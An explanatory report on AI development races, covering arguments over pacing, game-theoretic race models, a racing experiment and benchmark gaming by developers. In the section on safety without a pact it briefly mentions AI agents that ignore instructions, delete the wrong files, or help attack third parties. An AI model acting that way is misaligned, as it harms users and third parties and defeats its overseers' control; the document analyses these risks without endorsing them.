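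Several rivals agreed with him in public. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among his supporters, and Altman promised to admit evaluators too. A few days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called racing "at all costs" absurd given the stakes (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*). But TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* noted later in September that none of the companies had named a model it would delay under the plan or said how long a delay would last. Anthropic had made a sacrifice by pausing some of its riskier training for several weeks, but that was before the essay.

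### Earlier benefits

The simplest argument for speed is that people need the benefits AI could bring. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reject racing but state this case fairly. An AGI that served human goals could cure diseases and raise economic growth, and other things being equal, it would be better to have those benefits sooner. Amodei agrees about the benefits, and writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

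Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, draws the opposite conclusion about pace. He said that companies should develop AI as fast as they can, "irrespective of anybody else", but should never ship unsafe products (CBS News, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed "as fast as we can"*). Some weeks earlier he had said that laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). Huang rejects a slowdown for everyone, but his two statements are compatible if each company decides for itself when to slow down.

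Nobody disputes that delaying AI loses some of its benefits, so the question is what the delay achieves. In Gan's model, each month of delay loses 0.25% of AI's final value, so waiting a year loses about 3%. That would be worthwhile if the year raised the chance of avoiding a catastrophe by more than about 3%, say from 90% to 93%. Someone who counts the patients who would die in the meantime could reasonably put the loss much higher. Huang sees almost nothing to gain from waiting, since he puts the chance that the world ends by 2030 at 0%.

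### A lead over a careless rival

Governments find the argument about China most persuasive. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said in September that America could not pause because the Chinese wouldn't, and that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters". President Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes similar warnings from both parties in Congress. It also quotes the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, who accepted that speed may reduce safety when he said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment (alignment is the work of making AI act as people intend).

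People who worry more about safety have their own argument for speed. A careful developer needs a large enough lead to stop and test its models without a careless one overtaking it. Alignment research may also depend on having the most capable models to study, and perhaps to do some of the research, in which case slowing AI progress would slow safety work too. Amodei partly agrees. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers couldn't have learned much from the weaker models of the time, but that there is plenty to study in today's models and an extra year or two would be worthwhile.

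Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum divide racing into two policies, avoiding anything that slows your own development and slowing your competitors down. Amodei rejects the first but accepts the second. He supports restrictions on the sale of advanced chips to China and better protection against model theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Huang, whose company makes the chips, wants full speed at home but opposes bans on selling American technology to China. According to Parekh, China and open-source AI divided the two men throughout 2026.

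Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a lead would improve safety, partly because a country committed to racing has already chosen speed over safety and is unlikely to stop and test once it is ahead. Racing also gives an opponent reasons to race, or even to start a war before it loses the race.

They represent the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. In the notation above, $a=3$, $b=0$, $c=4$ and $d=2$, and racing is better whatever the other side does. But suppose that any racing at all brings a 50% chance of a disaster that leaves both sides with nothing. Racing alone is then worth only 2 on average, and racing together is worth 1. Holding back is now better if

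$$3p > 2p + (1-p), \quad \text{or} \quad p > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

A country should therefore hold back if it thinks its opponent is more likely than not to do the same, and race otherwise. The 50% is only an illustration, and at low levels of danger the original dilemma remains. In this example, the dispute between Bessent and his critics is about the value of $p$. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it implausible that an opponent is certain to race, and they argue that cooperation and deterrence can influence its choice.

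The law professors Arbel and Tokson raise a more basic objection. They think the contest with China, unlike a race, has no finish line, only temporary leads that soon disappear. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it kept the method secret. But the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own version four months later. A leader that speeds up may therefore speed up its rivals too. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that leads in stealth aircraft and advanced chipmaking machines have lasted for decades, because those depend on factories and practical know-how that are hard to copy. They also accept that recursive self-improvement could make a lead permanent, but only if its returns keep compounding,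 which they doubt.

Askell and colleagues point out that companies in a race with no finish line still speed up to stay ahead, especially when the gap is small. Short leads are also a problem for advocates of pacing. According to a September Mozilla report cited by Tom's Hardware, the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, were just over four months behind the best closed American ones. If their developers could keep up the same pace alone, they would overtake a leader that stopped for a year, but if they depend on copying the leader, they would slow down too. Arbel and Tokson's examples suggest a good deal of copying, but they don't show how far Chinese developers would get without it.

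### Safety without a pact

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, thinks that competition already rewards care. In a post on 15 September, he predicted that any laboratory that neglected alignment would fall behind, because people won't want agents that ignore their instructions. Companies also face heavy liability for harm (Thomas, 2026, *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development*). As proof, Zuckerberg pointed to Meta, which had delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security without asking anyone else to wait (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). Nvidia's Jensen Huang makes a similar argument, saying that existing laws on product liability and unauthorised access are sufficient (CBS News, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*).

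Zuckerberg's argument is close to Amodei's race to the top. Both men expect the market to reward a safer company, but they disagree about whether the reward is large enough. Zuckerberg's argument is most convincing for faults that a customer notices, such as an agent deleting the wrong files. It is less convincing for a model that does exactly what its customer wants while helping to attack someone else. Liability also comes after the harm. Weeks before Zuckerberg's post, Meta had agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims that it designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children, though it did not admit wrongdoing. A sum that large should make any company more careful, but liability can't be enforced after a catastrophe that destroys the company or the courts.

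The Muse delay shows that a company can hold back a product without a pact. But Alberto thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and that others will struggle to catch up. If he is right, Meta had less of a lead to lose than Anthropic or OpenAI would.

### Who gains from caution

Some critics suspect the large developers want rules because rules would protect them. Testing and paperwork cost a big company a smaller share of its revenue than they cost a newcomer, and an agreed slowdown would spare the leaders from outspending one another. JD Vance, the US Vice President, said the companies' requests for regulation came off as "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to TechRadar. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said people should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions from competition law while lobbying for new regulation. In China,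 the *Global Times* accused Amodei of trying to use "regulatory monopolies" to hold the country back.

The timing of the calls for pacing has added to suspicion about the companies' motives. Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that the calls came just as Chinese open-weight models were undercutting American companies on price. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, warned against letting the companies form a "safety cartel". Both think the companies are genuinely worried about safety and also worried about money. Von Thun wants outsiders to write the rules, as the European Union has done with its AI Act.

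Alex Bores, a New York legislator, suspects the opposite. He says technology companies have a long history of publicly supporting something while paying lobbyists to prevent it. If he is right, the danger is that no rules will be adopted.

People who argue for speed have interests too. Nvidia sells the chips that developers use to race, and demand for them has made it the world's most valuable company, at $5.3 trillion. Huang replies that Nvidia would lose value if the industry deployed AI unsafely. That is true, but Nvidia would suffer only part of the harm from a disaster, and the same externality weakens every other company's caution.

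A rule's design gives some indication of whether the rule is good, which the motives behind it can't show. Askell and colleagues note that companies can agree on a level of care and still compete on everything else, whereas a price-fixing cartel exists to make customers pay more. A requirement to admit evaluators is easy to defend on these grounds. A shared limit on the speed of development is harder to defend, because customers would have to wait longer for better products, even if the limit also made them safer.

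### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement would remain even if everyone had pure motives, because the two sides expect different outcomes. They disagree most about the size of the danger. According to Curi and colleagues, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. Huang puts it at zero, and more evidence about markets would not reconcile the two estimates.

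Other questions are easier to investigate, such as whether customers, recruits and investors can recognise a more careful developer and would give up anything to choose it, whether an early lead lasts long enough to be worth a risk, and whether followers slow down when the leader does. It also matters what researchers would learn in an extra year. Delay would improve safety if they learned how to keep more capable models under control, as Amodei expects, but it would mostly waste time if they could learn little until those models exist.

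## Does knowing a rival's position make a developer less careful?

A developer considering another month of safety tests will want to know how close its rivals are, and public scores show this within days of a release. Knowing could reduce the pressure to hurry if the developer had been overestimating its rivals. In the best-known model of an AI race, however, competitors do best when nobody knows where anyone stands. In later models, knowledge can help, especially when a company can see a rival slow down and has time to respond.

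### A race with a single choice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models $n$ teams competing to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability $c$, which measures how fast it could go without precautions, and picks a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster, so the risk depends only on the winner's safety level.

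A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If another team succeeds, the payoff is $1 - e$, where $e$ is the enmity between teams. At $e = 0$ a team doesn't mind who wins, and at $e = 1$ a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity need not involve hostility. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) point out in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that a company may prefer a rival's success to a disaster just because the first mover's advantage is modest.

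Suppose every team knows every other team's capability. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between the strongest team and the second strongest. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the runner-up can beat it by choosing a safety level just below $s - \Delta$. Winning in this way is worth almost $s - \Delta$ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth $(1-e)s$. The runner-up will therefore undercut the leader if

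$$s - \Delta > (1-e)s, \quad \text{or} \quad s > \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

To stay in front, the leader has to lower its safety until undercutting no longer pays:

$$s_{\text{top}} = \min\left(\frac{\Delta}{e},\ 1\right)$$

With an enmity of 0.5, a leader with capability 0.80 is 0.05 ahead of a runner-up with 0.75. The leader's safety is then only 0.1, so the chance of disaster is 90%. If the leader raised its safety to 0.5, as it might prefer, the runner-up could win with a level just under 0.45 and would expect a payoff of almost 0.45 instead of 0.25. If the runner-up's capability is only 0.40, the gap is 0.4, the leader's safety is 0.8 and the chance of disaster falls to 20%. Once the gap reaches 0.5, the leader can choose total safety.

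The narrow case seems closer to the present frontier, where Parekh found Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models equally capable. But $\Delta$ measures a lead relative to the speed a team would gain by dropping all its precautions, so even a short lead counts as a wide gap if precautions take little time. Nobody knows how to convert three points on a leaderboard into a value of $\Delta$.

### Three states of knowledge

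Armstrong and colleagues compare this case with one in which each team knows only its own capability and another in which no team knows any capability, even its own. In all three, each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, with every value equally likely. Skill largely decides the race when $\mu$ is high, but a team can gain a lot by skimping on safety when $\mu$ is low.

A team that knows nothing chooses $s = \mu/(en)$, or total safety if that comes to more than 1. A team that knows only its own capability $x$ chooses $s = x/(en - e + 1)$, again up to a limit of 1, so stronger teams are safer. Applying the formulas to a race between two teams gives these chances of disaster:

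| Enmity $e$ | Importance of skill $\mu$ | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

A race is always safest when teams know nothing about where they stand. A team without that knowledge can't tell whether, or how much, it would have to cut safety to win. A small cut improves its chances only a little, because its rival could be any distance ahead or behind. But a runner-up that knows the exact gap can work out how large a cut it would need to win.

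In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to that state of ignorance, because they knew their resources but not how hard the problem was or which methods would solve it. Today's companies know more, since they can at least run their own models on the standard tests. A public leaderboard therefore moves a developer from the fourth column of the table to the fifth, which can either reduce or increase the danger. At an enmity of 0.5, the move lowers the chance of disaster from 56% to 42% when $\mu$ is 1, but raises it from 19% to 23% when $\mu$ is 2.

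The direction of the effect changes because different teams take the risks. When capabilities are private, weak teams take the largest risks, but a weak team wins only if every other team is weaker, which quickly becomes rare as $\mu$ rises. When capabilities are public, even a strong leader takes risks if the runner-up is close, and close races remain fairly common as $\mu$ rises. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to share information when both enmity and $\mu$ are low, and to keep it secret when either is higher. They also warn that secrecy can damage the trust teams would need to reach an agreement.

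More competitors make close finishes more likely. At $e = 0.5$ and $\mu = 1$, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster under public information from 42% to 67%.

### When the gap turns out to be wide

In that model the highest score always wins, however small its lead. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) assume instead that a lead raises the probability of winning. They model states that want a powerful and dangerous military technology, and they call a race more decisive if a small lead raises that probability by more. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. Decisiveness is much the same property as Gan's contest sensitivity.

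Emery-Xu and colleagues explain that revealing capabilities has two opposing effects. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close have more reason to take risks. Without the information, states in either position would have to guess the size of the gap. The effect of publishing a ranking therefore depends partly on how close it shows the rivals to be. It may ease competition between a leader and a distant follower but encourage risk-taking between equals.

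The follower's behaviour also depends on how hostile the rivals are and how capable the follower is. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models when states in an international race deploy a technology before they have learned how to reduce its risks. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is not very capable, that state refrains from using the risky technology unless it catches up. In such a case, learning that a rival is well ahead would not lead the follower to act recklessly.

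Bova and colleagues used Armstrong and colleagues' model to test whether knowledge of positions can also spoil agreements, by giving the leading company less reason to share. They studied a windfall clause, under which companies promise in advance to give away a large part of any enormous profits from AI, and compared companies that sign before anyone knows who leads with companies that sign after all capabilities are public. The range of clauses that every company would accept was often wider when capabilities were public, and companies that had signed early rarely wanted to withdraw once they learned where they stood.

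### Watching a rival stop

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose once, and the race ends before anyone can react, whereas real companies make new decisions every week and can watch one another in between. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would probably favour a pause if he knew every competitor would pause as well. Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask what happens if each company can see whether the other has stopped.

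Two firms advance at the same constant speed until they stop, and a firm that has stopped can't start again. The risk of disaster depends on how advanced the leading firm's technology is, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the risk ends and each firm keeps earning from the technology it has built.

Each firm compares the percentage by which a little more progress would raise its profits, if its rival stood still, with the risk of disaster from making that progress. If another month would add 3% to profits and carry a 1% risk, the firm continues. It stops when the two are equal, such as when a later month would add 2% and carry a 2% risk.

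Fudenberg and Koh prove that when firms see each other's decisions immediately, neither goes past this point. If one firm stopped there, the other would choose to stop too. The first firm knows this, so it can stop without being left behind. The firm that goes further always gets at least as far as a monopolist would. Visibility therefore prevents the firms from racing on merely because each fears the other will, but it does not make them as cautious as the public might like.

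Now suppose a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay. If the average delay is long, a firm that stops can't count on its rival to respond by stopping soon, and there is an equilibrium in which both race forever and a disaster eventually happens with certainty. If the average delay is short, both always stop eventually, but each would prefer to see the other stop first, so they overshoot the stopping point. Under some further conditions on profits, the average overshoot has an upper limit proportional to the average delay.

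Trust matters as well as speed of detection. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm suspects that its rival may be a "crazy type" that will never stop. They study a case where both firms would gain by stopping immediately. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the firms may either stop immediately or race to disaster. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

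At the moderate level, better information can do harm before it does good. A firm that expects to find out quickly whether its rival has stopped loses little by waiting to see instead of stopping first. If both firms wait, neither stops. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when detection is faster still, because the rival can then respond soon enough. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore prevent a pause that firms would otherwise have started on trust.

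### Hidden models

Companies that talk about pacing mean something milder than stopping for good. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a second paper from September, models two firms that can change speed whenever they like. Safety research improves at a fixed speed $g$, which is slower than a firm's top speed. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm's capability stays at or below the level that safety research can handle. Above that level, the risk of disaster grows with how far the firm exceeds it. A firm's profits rise at rate $\alpha$ with its own capability and fall at rate $\beta$ with its rival's.

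If both firms slow from full speed to the pace of safety research, each gives up profit growth of $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$. If only one slows down, it gives up $(1-g)\alpha$. Fudenberg and Koh show that these two costs divide the possible races into three kinds:

- When the risk from racing is below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, the firms can't sustain pacing.
- When it lies between the two costs, both racing and pacing are stable, and which one the firms get depends on what each expects of the other.
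- When it is above $(1-g)\alpha$, pacing is stable and racing at full speed whatever happens is not.

With $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ and $g = 0.5$, for example, the dividing lines are at 0.5 and 1.

All this assumes that each firm sees the other's capability as it grows. In practice, companies use models internally for some time before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag $L$ between building a capability and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see that capability. A firm that has agreed to pace can then race in secret and build a lead of $(1-g)L$ before its rival finds out. The rival may start racing too, but it cannot close the gap.

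In the middle range of risk, pacing survives only if the lag is below a critical length. Fudenberg and Koh use a discount rate of 3 in their illustrations. At that rate, with the values above and a constant risk above the safe level, their formula gives a critical lag of 0.09 when the risk is 0.6 and 0.61 when it is 0.9. Lag is measured in the time a racing firm needs to gain one unit of capability, so these figures can't be converted to months. Pacing can survive a much longer lag in a more dangerous race because a firm that cheats also exposes itself to the danger. Once the risk passes the upper dividing line, pacing can survive any lag.

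A short lag makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it, because racing remains an equilibrium at every lag. The model also assumes that a system creates neither profit nor danger before deployment, which is doubtful for companies that already use their unreleased systems for research.

Public leaderboards don't shorten this lag, because they rank models that companies have already released. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an evaluator inside the company, such as METR, could shorten it by tracking unreleased work. That is the first step in Amodei's plan for pacing. But the evaluator would also have to share some of what it learns with the rival. If the company removes most of the evidence from the evaluator's report, the public may be reassured about safety practices while competitors still can't tell whether the company has sped up.

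### Why the models disagree

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, capabilities are fixed before the race begins, so knowing a rival's capability only helps a runner-up calculate how much safety to give up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms learn what a rival is doing in time to respond. Slowing down is less risky for a firm if it would soon notice a rival taking advantage, and the firm has less to gain from speeding up if the rival would soon notice.

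A ranking from a single day mostly reveals position, which is the dangerous kind of information if the companies are close. A long series of scores also reveals whether a rival is speeding up. Scores such as the perplexity figures OpenAI has disclosed would be more useful for pacing if they covered unreleased models and appeared often. Publishing the research itself would have a larger effect than publishing a ranking or a series of scores, because in Gan's model it removes the lead that the companies are competing for.

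The models also differ on whether a shared disaster deters firms, because a firm is deterred only if it believes its own caution will change the total risk. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that a shared disaster deters nobody, and that a more harmful one widens the range of conditions in which firms deploy even though they expect to lose by deploying. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms also share the disaster, but one firm's restraint can lead the other to hold back, which lowers the risk for both.

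That belief depends on trust and monitoring, so it is hard to say in general whether a developer should know its rivals' positions. The case against a precise ranking is fairly strong when two companies are nearly level and cannot check on each other, but it weakens once each can verify what the other is building.

### An experiment with 338 players

All of this is theory about perfectly rational competitors. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, put people in a similar position. They recruited 471 participants online, 340 of whom finished, and analysed the choices of 338. Participants played in pairs, each as a company in a technological race.

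In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by one step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earned more points right away. If both players chose Safe, they earned 1 point each, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

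Only the winner then faced the risk of a setback, which would wipe out all of that player's earnings from the race. The risk was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

Players had a strong incentive to play Unsafe once. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays Safe, a player who also plays Safe throughout ties and earns 59 points. Playing Unsafe once wins the whole prize and earns 110.4. Even with a maximum risk of 90%, one Unsafe round in nine adds only a 10% chance of losing everything, so the expected earnings are about 99. With a maximum of 60%, they are about 103. But if both players choose Unsafe every round and the maximum is 90%, each can expect only about 7 points.

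Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main hypotheses, and the data supported none of them. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but from the second round on, players chose it 56% of the time in both groups. The small difference between 99 and 103 points may partly explain this. They also expected a player's taste for risk to matter. Before the race, each player chose one of six gambles, which ranged from a certain payment to a large but uncertain one. This choice did not predict how often the player chose Unsafe.

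The researchers added the 10% group later, after seeing that people were not behaving as their original model predicted. Players in that group chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference from each of the other groups is barely statistically significant in a direct comparison, and it is not significant in the main regressions, which account for what happened earlier in the race.

Those regressions cover 2,888 decisions and are exploratory, because the researchers thought of them after the main hypotheses had failed. The clearest pattern is that players tended to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. In the fullest version, which lets the effects depend on one another, the coefficient is 0.607 when the player's own last move was Safe and the two players were about level. That would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to 65%. A simpler version gives a coefficient of 0.832.

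Even this result weakens in the type of analysis the researchers preregistered, which allows each pair its own general level of unsafe play. The coefficient falls to 0.282 and narrowly misses significance ($p = 0.057$), so some of the apparent copying may come from pairs in which both players were inclined to take risks anyway.

The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker, despite the paper's title. In the simpler regressions, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. The coefficients are 0.106 and 0.065 for each step of lead, and neither is significant at the usual 5% level. The fullest regression allows the effect of position to vary with the previous round. Adding up its terms gives the following:

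| Moves in the previous round | Effect of each step ahead on choosing Unsafe |
|---|---|
| Both Safe | −0.296 |
| Player Safe, opponent Unsafe | −0.078 |
| Player Unsafe, opponent Safe | +0.170 |
| Both Unsafe | +0.205 |

A negative number means that players who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe. This pattern is clear only after rounds in which both players chose Safe, which were a minority. For a player one step behind, the effect would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to 57%. It is barely significant ($p = 0.048$), and is not significant if the regression leaves out the player's first move of the game. After a player's own Unsafe move, the sign reverses, meaning that players who were ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again. The paper gives no margins of error for the combined figures, so the last three rows are rough.

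These numbers are hard to interpret because a player gets ahead only by choosing Unsafe more often than the opponent, so the players who are ahead tend to be those who prefer Unsafe. This could hide a real fear of falling behind. It could also mean that position has little effect of its own. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading the coefficients as causal effects.

They also built an evolutionary model, in which successful strategies spread through a population. Two of its four strategies always play Safe or always play Unsafe, and the other two open with Safe or Unsafe and then copy the opponent's last move. The model broadly reproduces the difference between the groups, although none of its strategies depends on who is ahead. Much of the same pattern could therefore have come from people answering Unsafe with Unsafe.

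The experiment can't show what secrecy would do, because every player saw both players' last moves, progress, earnings and accumulated risk in every round. A proper test would hide the opponent's progress from some pairs. It might also show other pairs the opponent's moves but not their total progress, to separate the effect of knowing a rival's position from that of knowing how the rival behaves. The test would also need a disaster that hurt both players, because in this experiment an Unsafe player put nobody else's money at risk and so had no need to hold back to protect the other player.

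### Leaderboards outside the laboratory

Contests on the website Kaggle come closer to real development. Companies and researchers post a dataset and a prize, and teams compete to make the best predictions while a public leaderboard ranks their attempts. In theory, the ranking could lower effort, because people far behind may give up, or raise it, because people near the top work harder to stay there. Lemus and Marshall (2021), in *Dynamic Tournament Design*, estimated the net effect from Kaggle data and also ran a randomised trial in which only some student contests had a leaderboard. Competitors reacted in different ways, but on average a leaderboard led to better results.

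That supports the idea that visible rankings increase effort among people competing for a prize, but it doesn't show that rankings make them less careful. A bad prediction on Kaggle harms nobody, so contestants have no safety work to neglect, and an organiser who wants accurate predictions benefits from the extra effort.

The best-known reaction by an AI company to a rival's position came in December 2025, when Sam Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI, according to press reports of an internal memo. Google's Gemini 3, released a few weeks earlier, had overtaken OpenAI's models on many benchmarks. Altman told staff to focus on improving ChatGPT and postpone other projects, including advertising and AI agents for shopping and health. OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.2, less than two weeks later.

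The episode is useful because it connects a competitor's progress to a decision inside a company, a link that outsiders usually have to assume. But the projects that Altman is known to have delayed were commercial, and a model released so soon after the memo must have been well under way before it. We would need to know whether the safety teams lost people or testing time that month to tell whether the company became less careful. Google was also gaining users, so Altman might have done the same even if nobody had published benchmark scores.

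## Do benchmarks change what developers build, or only what they report?

A developer can get a better benchmark score in three ways. It can improve its model at the kind of work the benchmark samples. It can train the model for the test itself, for instance on questions in the same format, which does little for the model's other work. Or it can leave the model unchanged and publish only the most flattering results. Gemini 3's scores worried OpenAI because people took them to mean that Google had done the first and built a better model.

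Real improvement brings more capable models sooner, and it may take staff and chips away from safety. Training for a test also uses staff and chips, but it adds so little capability that it might slow the race slightly. It can also make a product worse if the test rewards something that leaves users worse off. Selective reporting takes little effort and doesn't change the model. But an inflated score, however the developer got it, can make a trailing company appear to have caught up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that competitors who learn they are close have more reason to take risks.

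Benchmarks have changed what developers build. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, sped up the adoption of deep learning, the method behind today's AI. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) point out in *Leaderboard Incentives* that traditional benchmarks came with fixed training data, so nobody could get ahead by collecting better data. Models that did well on ImageNet also tended to do well on other sets of images. Benchmarks for language models usually supply only the test and let developers choose their own training data, which leaves much more room to train for the test questions.

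### A leaderboard as a game

Chen and colleagues study this kind of preparation, which people in the field call "benchmaxxing". A developer might collect examples that match the benchmark's format and marking scheme, without training on the actual test questions, which nearly everyone regards as cheating. Benchmark rules often don't forbid benchmaxxing, and outsiders can hardly detect it.

In their model, each developer has an AI model of fixed quality $\theta$. The developers know one another's quality, but the person who designs the benchmark does not. The game has three steps:

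1. The designer announces an amount of tuning, $\Delta$, that every model will receive before the test. On an ordinary leaderboard this is zero.
2. All the developers decide at the same time how much extra tuning, $e$, to give their own models for this particular test.
3. Each model scores $v(\theta, e + \Delta)$, and the leaderboard ranks the scores. The developer in place $r$ gains a reward $R_r$, such as users and publicity, and pays the cost of its tuning, $c(e)$.

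The benchmark's designer wants a ranking by quality but can't stop developers from preparing for the test or control how much a high rank is worth.

The results depend on several conditions. With equal tuning, a better model must score higher. Each extra step of tuning must raise the score by no more than the step before and require at least as many resources, and scores must eventually level off. The extra tuning that a weaker model needs to match a stronger one must not shrink as the target score rises. The better model must win any tie.

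Under these conditions, if the developers ever settle on fixed amounts of tuning, every amount is zero and the ranking is correct. The developer in last place gains nothing from tuning that leaves it last, so it stops. The developer above it then has nobody to fend off, so it stops too, and so on up the table. But this outcome lasts only if no developer can profit by overtaking the model just above its own. For every place $r$ below the top, that requires

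$$c(e_r) \geq R_{r-1} - R_r$$

where $e_r$ is the extra tuning needed to overtake. If this fails for even one pair of neighbours, the game has no stable outcome.

Suppose the weaker of two developers needs 2 units of tuning to overtake the stronger, and moving from second place to first is worth 10 units of tuning to either. If neither tunes, the weaker developer gains by doing slightly more than 2 units. The stronger one can then retake the lead with a little tuning of its own. They keep outdoing each other until the weaker developer would need more than 10 units to lead, at which point it does better to do no tuning. The stronger one then no longer needs its tuning and stops too, which gives the weaker one a reason to start again.

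Chen and colleagues say in their abstract that current benchmarks have no equilibrium, but they prove this only for benchmarks on which some developer can overtake the one ranked just above it for less than the higher place is worth. This condition is plausible where scores are close together, as on tests that every good model nearly passes and new tests that every model fails. The proof also assumes that each developer picks a fixed amount of tuning, so an equilibrium could still exist if developers chose the amount at random.

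The paper's own condition implies that large gaps in reward between neighbouring places cause the instability, so a prize that goes only to the top model makes the contest for first place especially unstable. At one point, however, the paper attributes the instability to rewards that are too flat, which contradicts this condition.

### The same tuning for everyone

The remedy is called tune-before-test, and two of the three researchers had proposed it with a colleague in 2025. The designer tunes every model on the same task data before scoring it. Tuning has diminishing returns, so any private tuning then makes much less difference.

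The curve that Chen and colleagues fit to their data shows why a small amount can be enough. If two models have the same lowest and highest possible scores, the extra tuning $e$ that the weaker one needs satisfies

$$1 + \Delta + e = (1 + e_0)(1 + \Delta)^{1/\gamma}$$

Here $e_0$ is the number of steps the weaker model would need to overtake the stronger one without any common tuning, and $\gamma$ is how fast the weaker model learns from tuning compared with the stronger one. For one pair of models, Chen and colleagues estimate that $e_0$ is about 13.7 steps and $\gamma$ is about one third. Four steps of common tuning would then raise the number of steps needed to overtake from about 14 to about 1,800. A developer willing to use up to 1,000 steps to gain the higher place would no longer try. If the two models learned equally fast, the same four steps would raise the number needed only to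 about 69, and it would take about 72 steps of common tuning to deter that developer.

Chen and colleagues tested their assumptions on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, using size as a stand-in for quality. One benchmark, Winogrande, tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. Without common tuning, a developer could have changed the Winogrande ranking with 18 extra training steps, but after 3,000 steps of common tuning, they would have needed at least 384,668. The researchers calculated the larger figure from fitted curves rather than by training a model for that long. The models also came from one family and had similar earlier training, so the experiment is weak evidence about rivals that have prepared in different ways.

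Chen and colleagues don't name any leaderboard that has adopted tune-before-test, and the current rules of Arena, the leaderboard discussed below, don't include it. An evaluator would have to pay to tune every entry, and companies that keep their models closed would have to let an outsider tune them. The score would also partly reflect how well a model learns during the evaluation, which may not matter to a buyer who plans to use the model without tuning it.

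The model holds quality fixed, so it can't show whether leaderboards lead developers to build better AI. If tune-before-test worked as intended, a developer could rise on the leaderboard only by improving its AI. Developers might then shift some effort from preparing for tests to improving capability, which would make the ranking more accurate and the race faster.

### Private tests on Arena

Visitors to Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, type a question, read answers from two anonymous models, and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores, adjusting for the strength of each opponent. Excluding ties, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the votes, and a 10-point lead means winning about 51%.

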